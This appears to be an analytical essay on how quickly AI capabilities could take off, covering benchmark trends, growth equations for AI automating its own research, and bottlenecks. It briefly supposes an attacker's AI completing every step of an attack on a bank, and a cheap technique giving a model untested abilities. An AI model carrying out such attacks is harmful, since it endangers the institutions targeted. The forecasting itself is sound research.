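According to the general argument, thousands of researchers divide a heavily funded problem into many smaller ones. If an AI system needs all the parts to work, the other parts soon limit how much a breakthrough in one can improve it. If the parts can replace each other, total progress is the sum of many separate contributions, so a leap in one makes little difference. Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' search as evidence that large jumps are rare in such fields. Measures of overall performance fit this argument because they contained almost no jumps, but the full collection fits it less well because nearly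 a third of its trends contained a large one. Shah and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently radical new approach could replace the old subproblems with different ones.

For language models, the evidence comes from how benchmark scores rise with training computation. In 2024 Owen extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation, with an error of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in scores on eight common benchmarks, and that this factor rose smoothly as computation increased 100,000-fold.

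Single tasks were less predictable. On some, performance barely improved over a wide range of model sizes and then rose suddenly. Most of these jumps were under 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90 percent in one jump, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because it confused language models. Both jumps involved about a tenfold increase in computation. Testing models of intermediate size might have shown a steep slope instead, just as monthly data turn an 11-year jump into twelve small ones.

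Some of the leaps came from the scoring. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its reliability on each step rises from 70 to 80, 90 and 99 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3 to 11, 35 and 90 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that most of the apparent leaps on one large benchmark involved either all-or-nothing scoring or multiple-choice questions. They also found that the curves became smoother with scores that gave partial credit.

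This explains the leaps but doesn't make them harmless. As Shah and colleagues point out, people usually care about whether the model can do the whole task, and they may think of the smoother score only after the leap. A bank cares less about whether an attacker's AI gets seven or eight of the ten steps right than about whether it gets all ten. Shah and colleagues also worry about cheap techniques for getting more out of an existing model, since someone outside the company could discover one and give every user new abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

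These older studies cover models far weaker than today's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says it is still debated whether abilities really appear suddenly, but argues that capability keeps improving either way and that institutions can plan because the trend is steady. It bases this on six years in which capability improved predictably with computation and data. However, that trend is steady relative to those inputs, and institutions have to plan by the calendar.

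### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary. It sets the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the 2025 model GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between models are meaningful, according to Globaia, a website that plots the index.

The best score on the index has followed two fairly straight lines. Epoch AI estimates that it rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Counting from that date, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older type.

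There was probably a small jump as well as the change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, with a one-off gain between them. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. All three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks in which models get only five attempts.

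OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, less than three months after the previous record of 130. At the older pace of 6 to 8 points a year, that gain would have taken ten to thirteen months. By AI Impacts' rule, the jump was therefore roughly seven to ten months of extra progress. The scores are uncertain, so the jump could have been considerably smaller.

A ten-year jump at the same pace would have required 60 to 80 points in one release. The entire rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was only about 40 points; Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts Astra at 166. The thresholds that suit pyramids and steamships don't work for a field that moves this fast, so the absence of a "substantial" jump in AI is not reassuring. It makes more sense to measure jumps in AI in months of progress.

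Even measured in months, the index shows no clear jump in 2025 or 2026. Of the eleven models in Epoch AI's table that set a record between the start of 2025 and June 2026, none gained as much as two months on the 14-point line in a single step. GPT-6 Astra came out twelve weeks after the last of them and scored 3.5 points higher, compared with the 3.3 points expected from the trend. But the margins of error are often 2 or 3 points either way, so a jump of a month or two could easily go unnoticed.

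Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be an exception. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates its lead from Anthropic's own calculation of the index. Taken at face value, eight months' progress in two is a jump of about six months. But Anthropic may have optimized its models for the benchmarks it uses internally. The model may also have been unusually large, in which case some or all of the jump would disappear on a plot against computation, and later models could return to the old pace.

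Epoch AI refits the index's scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and according to its *Our latest work*, it switched to a new statistical method in November 2026. Joining old scores to new ones could create an artificial jump or remove a real one.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so this series, too, became steeper. The size of the change is less certain, since Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40 percent, which it dates to October 2024.

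The part of the series that METR can measure well shows little sign of a jump. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was slightly above the trend but well within the margin of error. At a stricter standard of 80 percent success, the model was on the trend or slightly below it.

After that, the series reaches the limit of what the test can measure. METR could report only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A true horizon of 20 hours would be roughly what one would have expected, while 200 hours would be an enormous jump that the test missed. The chart is consistent with both, so it is not evidence for or against a jump since spring 2026.

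ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite problem, because its record begins too low. It is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. On September 3, less than six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also reports a score of 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. The extra 37 points come from the change of harness, not from progress over time, and they support Shah and colleagues' worry that people can get more out of an existing model.

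Even the like-for-like rise is very large, and AI Impacts' rule can't measure its size because there is no earlier trend to extend. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models fail, so the early scores are all close to zero, whether the models are far from solving the tasks or close to it.

The shape of the rise depends on the scale. In percentage points, progress sped up from about 7 points a month before July to more than 20 a month afterwards. But if we treat the score as a chance of success, the odds rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 in roughly the first four months and to 1.7 in the next six weeks, roughly tripling every month throughout. Three scores are too few to establish any curve, but they are compatible with steady progress through the range where a percentage score changes fastest.

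The rise was also confined to one kind of task. From GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-6 Astra in September, the Epoch index rose by about 7.5 points, close to the 7 expected from its trend. By Shah and colleagues' standards, the rise on the test is a tolerable surprise, because it was narrow and the best score passed through 30 percent on the way. But models went from failing almost the whole test to solving most of it in less than six months.

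## Working out how many months a smooth takeoff takes

The number of months a smooth takeoff takes depends on how long AI takes to double on some measure, how many doublings the takeoff consists of, and whether the doublings get shorter or longer along the way. Since the 1990s, economists have had an equation for how research progress speeds up or slows down. Applied to AI systems that do their own research, it can give a smooth takeoff of either six months or twenty years.

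### The growth equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take the equation from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

(1/*A*) × (d*A*/d*t*) = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*.

- *A* is the efficiency of the technology, in this case AI software. The left side of the equation is its growth rate.
- *I* is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) determines how much it helps to add researchers at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 50 percent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
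- *β* (beta) determines how much harder improvements are to find as the software gets better. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* slows the same group of researchers down by about a quarter.
- *θ* (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* measures the returns to software research. Suppose research input *I* and software *A* each grow by a steady percentage every year. The growth rate of *A* can stay constant only if the added research input exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, so *λ* times the growth rate of *I* must equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Software then grows *r* times as fast as research input. In this steady state, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so software doubles *r* times each time cumulative effort doubles.

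Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to AI that does all the research itself. *A* is now the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields, and *c* is the stock of computation, which stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this into the equation gives

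(1/*A*) × (d*A*/d*t*) = *θc*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

The growth rate is therefore proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(*λ*−*β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is exactly 1, they all take the same time, and if it is below 1, they get longer, but software keeps improving.

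### Ten doublings

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. The table shows how long they take for three pairs of exponents, first when the initial doubling takes a month and then when it takes a year. The numbers are illustrative.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
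| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 | about 20 months | about 20 years |

In the top row, the doublings take 1 month, 0.87 months, 0.76 months and so on, down to 0.29 months for the tenth. For other numbers, let *D* be the length of the first doubling, *n* the number of doublings and *q* = 2^(*β*−*λ*). The total is

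*D* × (1 − *q*^*n*)/(1 − *q*),

or simply *D* × *n* when *q* is 1.

All six curves are smooth, because no doubling is more than 15 percent longer or shorter than the one before it. The curves in the last column are those in the previous column stretched by a factor of twelve, so a reader couldn't tell from a chart without dates whether it showed six months or six years.

Discussions of this equation often focus on whether *r* is above or below 1, which determines whether progress would eventually run away or fizzle out. Over ten doublings, the length of the first doubling can matter more. Lowering *r* from 1.5 to 0.67 makes the takeoff about three and a half times as long, while lengthening the first doubling from a month to a year makes it twelve times as long. The duration also depends on the sizes of *λ* and *β*, not only on *r*. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 also give *r* = 1.5, but because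 they are closer together, progress accelerates less and the ten doublings take 7.5 months instead of 5.8.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same feedback with a toy model. A single AGI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. If the one after that requires eighteen, four AGIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each later doubling also requires half again as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and all the doublings together take less than eight months, however many there are. Eth and Davidson stress that their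 analysis depends only on ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not on discontinuous jumps.

Even a fizzle can be quick. With *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that the leading AI systems improve by roughly this much in a year today, counting better hardware and higher spending as well as better software.

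The formula can't hold forever. In the top row of the table, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 months, but no program can become infinitely efficient, and improvement would slow as software approached its limits. The formula is useful for a stated number of doublings, provided there is reason to think software can improve that much.

### Four years, two years, one year

The same arithmetic applies to world output, and so to the four-year and one-year doublings in Christiano's test. People often assume that a takeoff that is slow by this test would leave them plenty of time.

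Suppose the doublings take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on. Everything after the four-year doubling then takes

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

In theory, the economy would have doubled any number of times by the end of those four years. The tenth doubling, counting the four-year one as the first, would take about three days. Factories can't multiply that quickly, so the sequence must break down at some point, but several doublings could happen first.

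Doubling times halve like this when the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* writes the growth rate as *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential when *B* = 0, with constant doubling times, and each doubling takes half as long as the last when *B* = 1. *B* has the same role as *λ* − *β* in the equation for software.

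Christiano's definition doesn't require each doubling to take half as long as the last. If doublings take 4 years, 1 year, 3 months and so on, the takeoff only just counts as slow, because the one-year doubling begins as soon as the four-year one ends. All the doublings after the four-year one then take 16 months in total. If each doubling instead takes nine-tenths as long as the last, the takeoff still counts as slow, but the doublings after the four-year one take 36 years in total.

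Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output has taken to double since the year 0. The doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the current one has already taken more than 20. They became much shorter until 1975 and have lengthened since. Someone who expects the next doublings to take 4, 2 and 1 years is predicting that AI will restart an acceleration that ended about fifty years ago. The prediction may well be right, but it has to rest on what AI can do, because output has not followed such a curve recently.

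### How long the first doubling takes

The first doubling matters a great deal. One way to estimate its length is to divide the amount of research needed by the number of AI workers available, as Davidson does in a calculation quoted by Astral Codex Ten.

1. He supposes that 20,000 good researchers work on AI software and that it doubles every two years or so. A doubling then takes 40,000 researcher-years.
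2. He assumes that by the time AGI arrives, the easier improvements are gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
3. He supposes that a company trains AGI over four months, using 10^32 operations, and then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run copies. If each copy needs 10^16 operations per second, the company can run about 100 million of them.
4. Four million researcher-years divided by 100 million workers is 0.04 years.

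That is about two weeks, and Davidson gives the answer as roughly a month.

The division assumes that 100 million workers get 100 million times as much done as one, which means *λ* is 1 in the growth equation. Suppose *λ* is 0.6. At 4 million researcher-years per doubling, the original 20,000 people would need 200 years. The AI workforce is 5,000 times as large but works only about 166 times as fast (5,000^0.6), so the doubling takes 14 months. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for working in parallel. The quick version leaves it out, but is still useful for showing how many workers a company could have on the first day.

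Faster workers are better than more workers in this respect, since one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't have to coordinate with 29 others. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group Davidson now works with, treats the two separately. It starts from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises total research labor 900-fold. In a simple economic model with *λ* = 0.6, where thinking and computation for experiments each account for half of progress, the extra copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15.

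Five AI researchers gave similar answers in a survey. When asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to go about 5 times as fast, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software alone. When asked about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, they gave estimates that combined to about 14 times for overall progress, which Forethought converts to 28 times for software. The answers depended a good deal on how the interviewer asked the question, and the sample was very small. Forethought settled on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

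Forethought assumes that software has recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. Eth and Davidson start from a doubling time of about six months and suggest that full automation might reduce it to a month or two. But their six months covers only efficiency gains, whereas Forethought also counts gains in ability, converting them into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, so its doublings come more often. Combining Forethought's 11 days with another source's estimate of the number of doublings to superintelligence may therefore give a much shorter takeoff than either source supports.

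### How long the acceleration lasts

After the initial speed-up, *r* determines whether progress gets faster or slower. Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Its best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record their tests and the resulting gains. That estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other fields, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but the data were too sparse to rule out lower values.

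Measured in months, this uncertainty is lopsided, because low returns can make the later doublings very long but high returns can't shorten the first one. If *λ* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 14 months at *r* = 0.83. They take about 8 months if *r* is two standard errors higher and nearly five years if it is two standard errors lower.

Forethought's estimate of *r* starts from Epoch AI's finding that the training efficiency of image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought doubles this figure because companies can use more efficient training to build more capable models, then raises it to about 4 to allow for improvements that developers make after training. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because computation for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be getting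 bigger machines that make new methods possible, and to 1.2 because researchers will have used up more of the easy improvements by 2030. Each of these adjustments is larger than the 0.2 by which the final estimate exceeds the threshold of 1. Forethought therefore uses a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives only about a 60 percent probability that progress at first keeps accelerating.

The third quantity Forethought estimates is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A person learns over a lifetime with the equivalent of about 10^24 operations. If the first AI that can fully automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it will be 10,000 times less efficient than a person, though Forethought allows for anything from 100 to a million times. People aren't perfectly efficient learners either, since they live for only a few decades, spend most of their time on other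 things, and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints. Adding up guesses about inefficiencies like these, Forethought concludes that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten in all. The effective compute used for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. This is the most speculative of the estimates. Epoch AI has documented a 100-fold gain in training efficiency over three years, but nothing much bigger over any period.

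Forethought's model assumes that *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and got the following probabilities.

| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

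Three years of progress is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. Forethought counts progress from all sources when it measures the recent pace, but only software improves in the simulation, because the stock of chips stays fixed.

A rough calculation with the median values shows where these numbers come from. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so software alone would need six years' worth of advances to match three years of progress from all sources. At one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings. If each takes 11 days, they take nine months. With *r* at 1.2 and Forethought's median penalty for parallel work, each doubling is only about 3 percent shorter than the last, which reduces the total to a little over six months. Falling returns would add back some of that time. Most of the compression therefore comes from the initial speed-up,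 and three years' progress would fit into one year even if progress didn't accelerate afterwards.

Ten years of progress would take 80 doublings, or two and a half years at a constant 11 days each. The doublings would take about ten months if *r* stayed at 1.2, but in the model *r* falls as software improves. This helps explain why the probability drops from 60 percent to 20. Making several years' progress in one year depends mainly on the initial speed-up, but making ten years' progress in one year usually also requires returns to stay high for a long time.

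Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. The model leaves out human decisions to slow down and assumes that limited computation has a fairly mild effect on returns. It also assumes smooth trends throughout, so none of the results above require a jump.

### Takeoffs that start before full automation

The periods estimated so far begin when AI can do all AI research. Davidson's three-year estimate begins earlier, when AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks. He also lets the supply of chips and spending on AI grow. According to Astral Codex Ten, his model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty additional ones, and he ran it with many combinations of values.

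The length of a smooth takeoff depends on how quickly developers achieve the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute that Davidson thinks is necessary. He expects effective compute to grow more than 5-fold a year during this period, and thinks it could grow as much as 100-fold. At 5-fold a year, the increase takes nearly six years, and at 100-fold it takes two. A three-year takeoff requires average growth of about 21.5-fold a year.

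In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research makes the takeoff about two and a half times shorter than it would otherwise be. He expects AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 by the start of the takeoff, and that factor to rise as AI takes over more of the work.

Davidson gives about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress were continuous, and about a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five years. A continuous takeoff could last less than a year if it requires a smaller increase in effective compute than he thinks. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and a similar increase in the size of an AI model would take only about ten times as much training computation. If effective compute were growing 100-fold a year, that would take six months. But AI may be able to do 20 percent of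 tasks by relying on its speed and memory, long before it can do the tasks for which those strengths aren't much help. This is one reason he leaves a 40 percent chance that takeoff will last more than five years.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a different method for the scenario *AI 2027*. It defines a series of milestones and estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI help or additional training compute. It then divides that time by how much AI speeds up software research. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Next come an AI that matches the best human researcher, one that is vastly better at research than any human, and finally superintelligence.

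| Step | Time for humans alone (median) | Speed-up, from start to end of the step | Simulated calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

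(The 4 years apply if the coder isn't already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that it is, in which case the step takes no time.)

In the middle row, 19 years divided by 25 is about nine months, and divided by 250 is less than one month. The speed-up grows from 25 to 250 during the step, so the actual time must be between those two figures. If the speed-up grows by the same percentage for each equal part of the work, the step takes about three and a half months, in line with the simulation. Over the whole takeoff, AI does more than a century of human research in about a year without skipping a stage.

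The 19 years come from another extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that when AI can replace the company's median researcher, its software embodies about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate. They estimate that matching the best researcher takes another 5 human-only years, which multiplies the total by 1.5, to 15. They define the next step as twice as large, so the total has to grow by the same factor twice more, to nearly 34 years, which is 19 more than 15. Doubling the 5-year guess to 10 would make the next step 60 years, about three times as long.

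The speed-ups are also partly guesses. To arrive at the factor of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland compared three methods. Multiplying separate advantages together gave 417, which they considered too high. The other two methods, based on small, informal surveys, gave 26 and 24, and they trusted these results more.

If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, a takeoff of anywhere from three months to more than seventy years. People usually quote only the median of about a year. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and they have since replaced the forecast with a new model.

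The one-year and three-year figures differ partly because they start from different points. When a superhuman coder arrives, AI is already speeding up software research fivefold, whereas Davidson's takeoff begins when the factor is below 2. For the last stretch, from AGI to superintelligence, Astral Codex Ten quotes him as expecting 1 to 12 months, which is quite close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. Forethought's model gives about a 20 percent chance of a faster takeoff than their median scenario. These three estimates aren't independent, because Davidson worked on two of them, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used some of the same survey answers as Forethought.

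### A sudden change of pace without a jump

A takeoff can also include a sudden change without having any jumps. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, ask how long AI progress will take to go from being driven by people to being driven by AI, and how much faster it will be afterwards. They define this transition as starting when adding 1 percent more AI workers helps a tenth as much as adding 1 percent more people, and ending when it helps nine-tenths as much. They admit that these thresholds are arbitrary, but think that with any such choice the transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and the pace of progress could double or increase a hundredfold.

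If the transition is very short, the pace of progress changes abruptly, but the level doesn't. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every six months and then, overnight, starts to improve ten times as fast. On the first day it rises by about 4 percent instead of 0.4 percent, so a chart of the level has a sharp corner but no gap. A trick that doubled the efficiency of all existing software overnight would cause a gap equal to six months of progress, but efficiency might then keep doubling every six months.

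These events have very different effects on how long ten doublings take.

| What happens at the start | Jump in the level? | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 60 months |
| A trick doubles efficiency overnight | yes | 54 months |
| The pace rises tenfold overnight | no | 6 months |
| The pace rises tenfold over one year | no | 13 months |
| The pace rises tenfold over five years | no | 31 months |

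(In the last two rows, the pace rises by a steady percentage each month. In the last one, the ten doublings are complete before the pace has reached ten times its original level.)

The jump saves six months out of sixty. The change of pace saves 54 months if it happens overnight, and still saves 29 if it takes five years. Someone who looked only for jumps would pick out the one event in the table that makes the least difference to the calendar. (A single large jump could of course cover all ten doublings at once, but then there would be no smooth takeoff to time.)

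Davidson and colleagues don't expect the pace to change overnight, because AI will take over the tasks in AI research gradually and training a new leading model takes about three months. They expect the most sudden change in software, where the work is all done on computers and the delays are short. In chip design, getting new technology into factories and producing a stock of new chips would take many months, and in chip production, building a new factory takes years. But if AI that improves its own software becomes much more capable before it starts working on chips, it might then automate chip design very suddenly and shorten some of these delays.

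When progress accelerates, the early part of the curve also takes more months than the later part. In the example with *r* = 1.5 and a first doubling of one month, the first five doublings take nearly four months and the last five take less than two. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a smooth curve that is much more lopsided. It runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Available computing power doubles every six months, and research with a given amount of it is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Gan takes the total of 18 months from the AI Futures Project and uses it as an input to the model, not as an estimate. On this curve, AI covers only about 18 percent of the distance in capability in the first nine months, reaches the halfway point after about 15 months, and covers the second half in the remaining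 three.

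## Testing the estimate against bottlenecks and current measurements

Takeoff could last a year or less only if AI researchers kept turning their numbers and speed into better software for many doublings in a row. Some possible obstacles would lengthen takeoff from months to years, while others are already included in the estimates or affect factories much more than software.

### What could slow takeoff down

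Ideas get harder to find because researchers can find each improvement only once, and they have already made some of the easiest ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The growth equation already includes this effect as *β*, so anyone who starts from Forethought's *r* of 1.2 and then lengthens the takeoff for the same reason counts it twice.

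Increasing difficulty doesn't always prevent acceleration, either. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that the world's population took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, partly because a larger population also had more ideas about how to grow food.

Experiments are a more serious problem, because they need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. If thinking can't replace experiments, a thousand times as many AI researchers with the same chips will mostly be waiting to run them. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, but their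 results were inconclusive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues, however, that people would use scarce equipment far better if thought were abundant, and that it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments.

Researchers could also run smaller experiments, but the results have to carry over to large models. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain from changes whose benefit doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an extreme case in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation. If *T* is 100, raising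 *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, and raising it further has no effect. They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were buying more chips every year and had little reason to look for others. Nobody has been able to test this, since the stock of chips has kept growing.

Training runs also limit the pace, because a new leading model takes about three months to train, however quickly its designers think. If every doubling of software efficiency required a new model, ten doublings would take two and a half years. But developers also improve existing models, for example with better tools and prompts, and MacAskill quotes an informal estimate by Anthropic that such enhancements are worth a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Training runs could also get shorter. If training methods become sixteen times as efficient,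 the same chips can produce a model with four times the effective compute in a quarter of the time, or about three weeks, though the developer then gets two doublings from that run instead of four. Training time makes a takeoff of a few weeks hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out one that takes a year.

The tasks that AI can't do may limit overall progress. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks in AI research in unlimited amounts, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10 percent. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. With the more flexible proportions in Tadepalli's model, the limit is about 370-fold. Both limits rise as the share of tasks left to people shrinks.

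Bottlenecks can also arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI is good at improving. If each uses half the computation, eliminating the computation used by one of them only halves the total. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it can and slows when the other parts account for most of the computation.

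Factories lag furthest behind. According to MacAskill, new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, and even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built exceptionally quickly, took ten months. Local opposition can add to the delay. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. These delays don't directly limit a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses existing chips, but they matter if software alone can't sustain the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues give rough odds for each case, leaving aside regulation and any other human decision to slow down.

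| What AI improves | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | months to train a new model |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% | many months to get new designs into production |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | about 90% | years to build a factory |

The odds improve down the table because the returns from each kind of feedback add up. They estimate returns of about 4 for research on chip technology alone, compared with about 1 for software. So the feedback most likely to sustain an acceleration is also the slowest to start.

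### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Forethought's model starts when AI can already do all AI research. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, models a period in which AI takes over a growing share of it. In the usual growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

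He therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computation. Both have to improve fast enough while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the remaining tasks still move at human speed. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less computation.

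For each of the two, Tadepalli calculates a rate of return similar to *r*. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks doubles. A software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1:

efficiency returns = *g*ₑ/*g*ᵣ

capability returns = (*k* × *s* × *g*ₕ)/((1 − *σ*) × *g*ᵣ).

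The growth rates below are yearly and logarithmic, so 0.69 would mean doubling every year.

- *g*ₑ is the growth of efficiency. His best guess is 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, based mainly on how quickly the computation needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen.
- *g*ᵣ is the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year.
- *g*ₕ is the growth of METR's time horizon, 1.93, which means doubling every 131 days.
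- *s* is the share of that growth that came from better software and not from more computation, 0.46.
- *k* describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people.
- *σ* (sigma) measures how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. It is 0.61, where 0 would mean fixed proportions.

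Tadepalli then drew values for these inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| | Best guess | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

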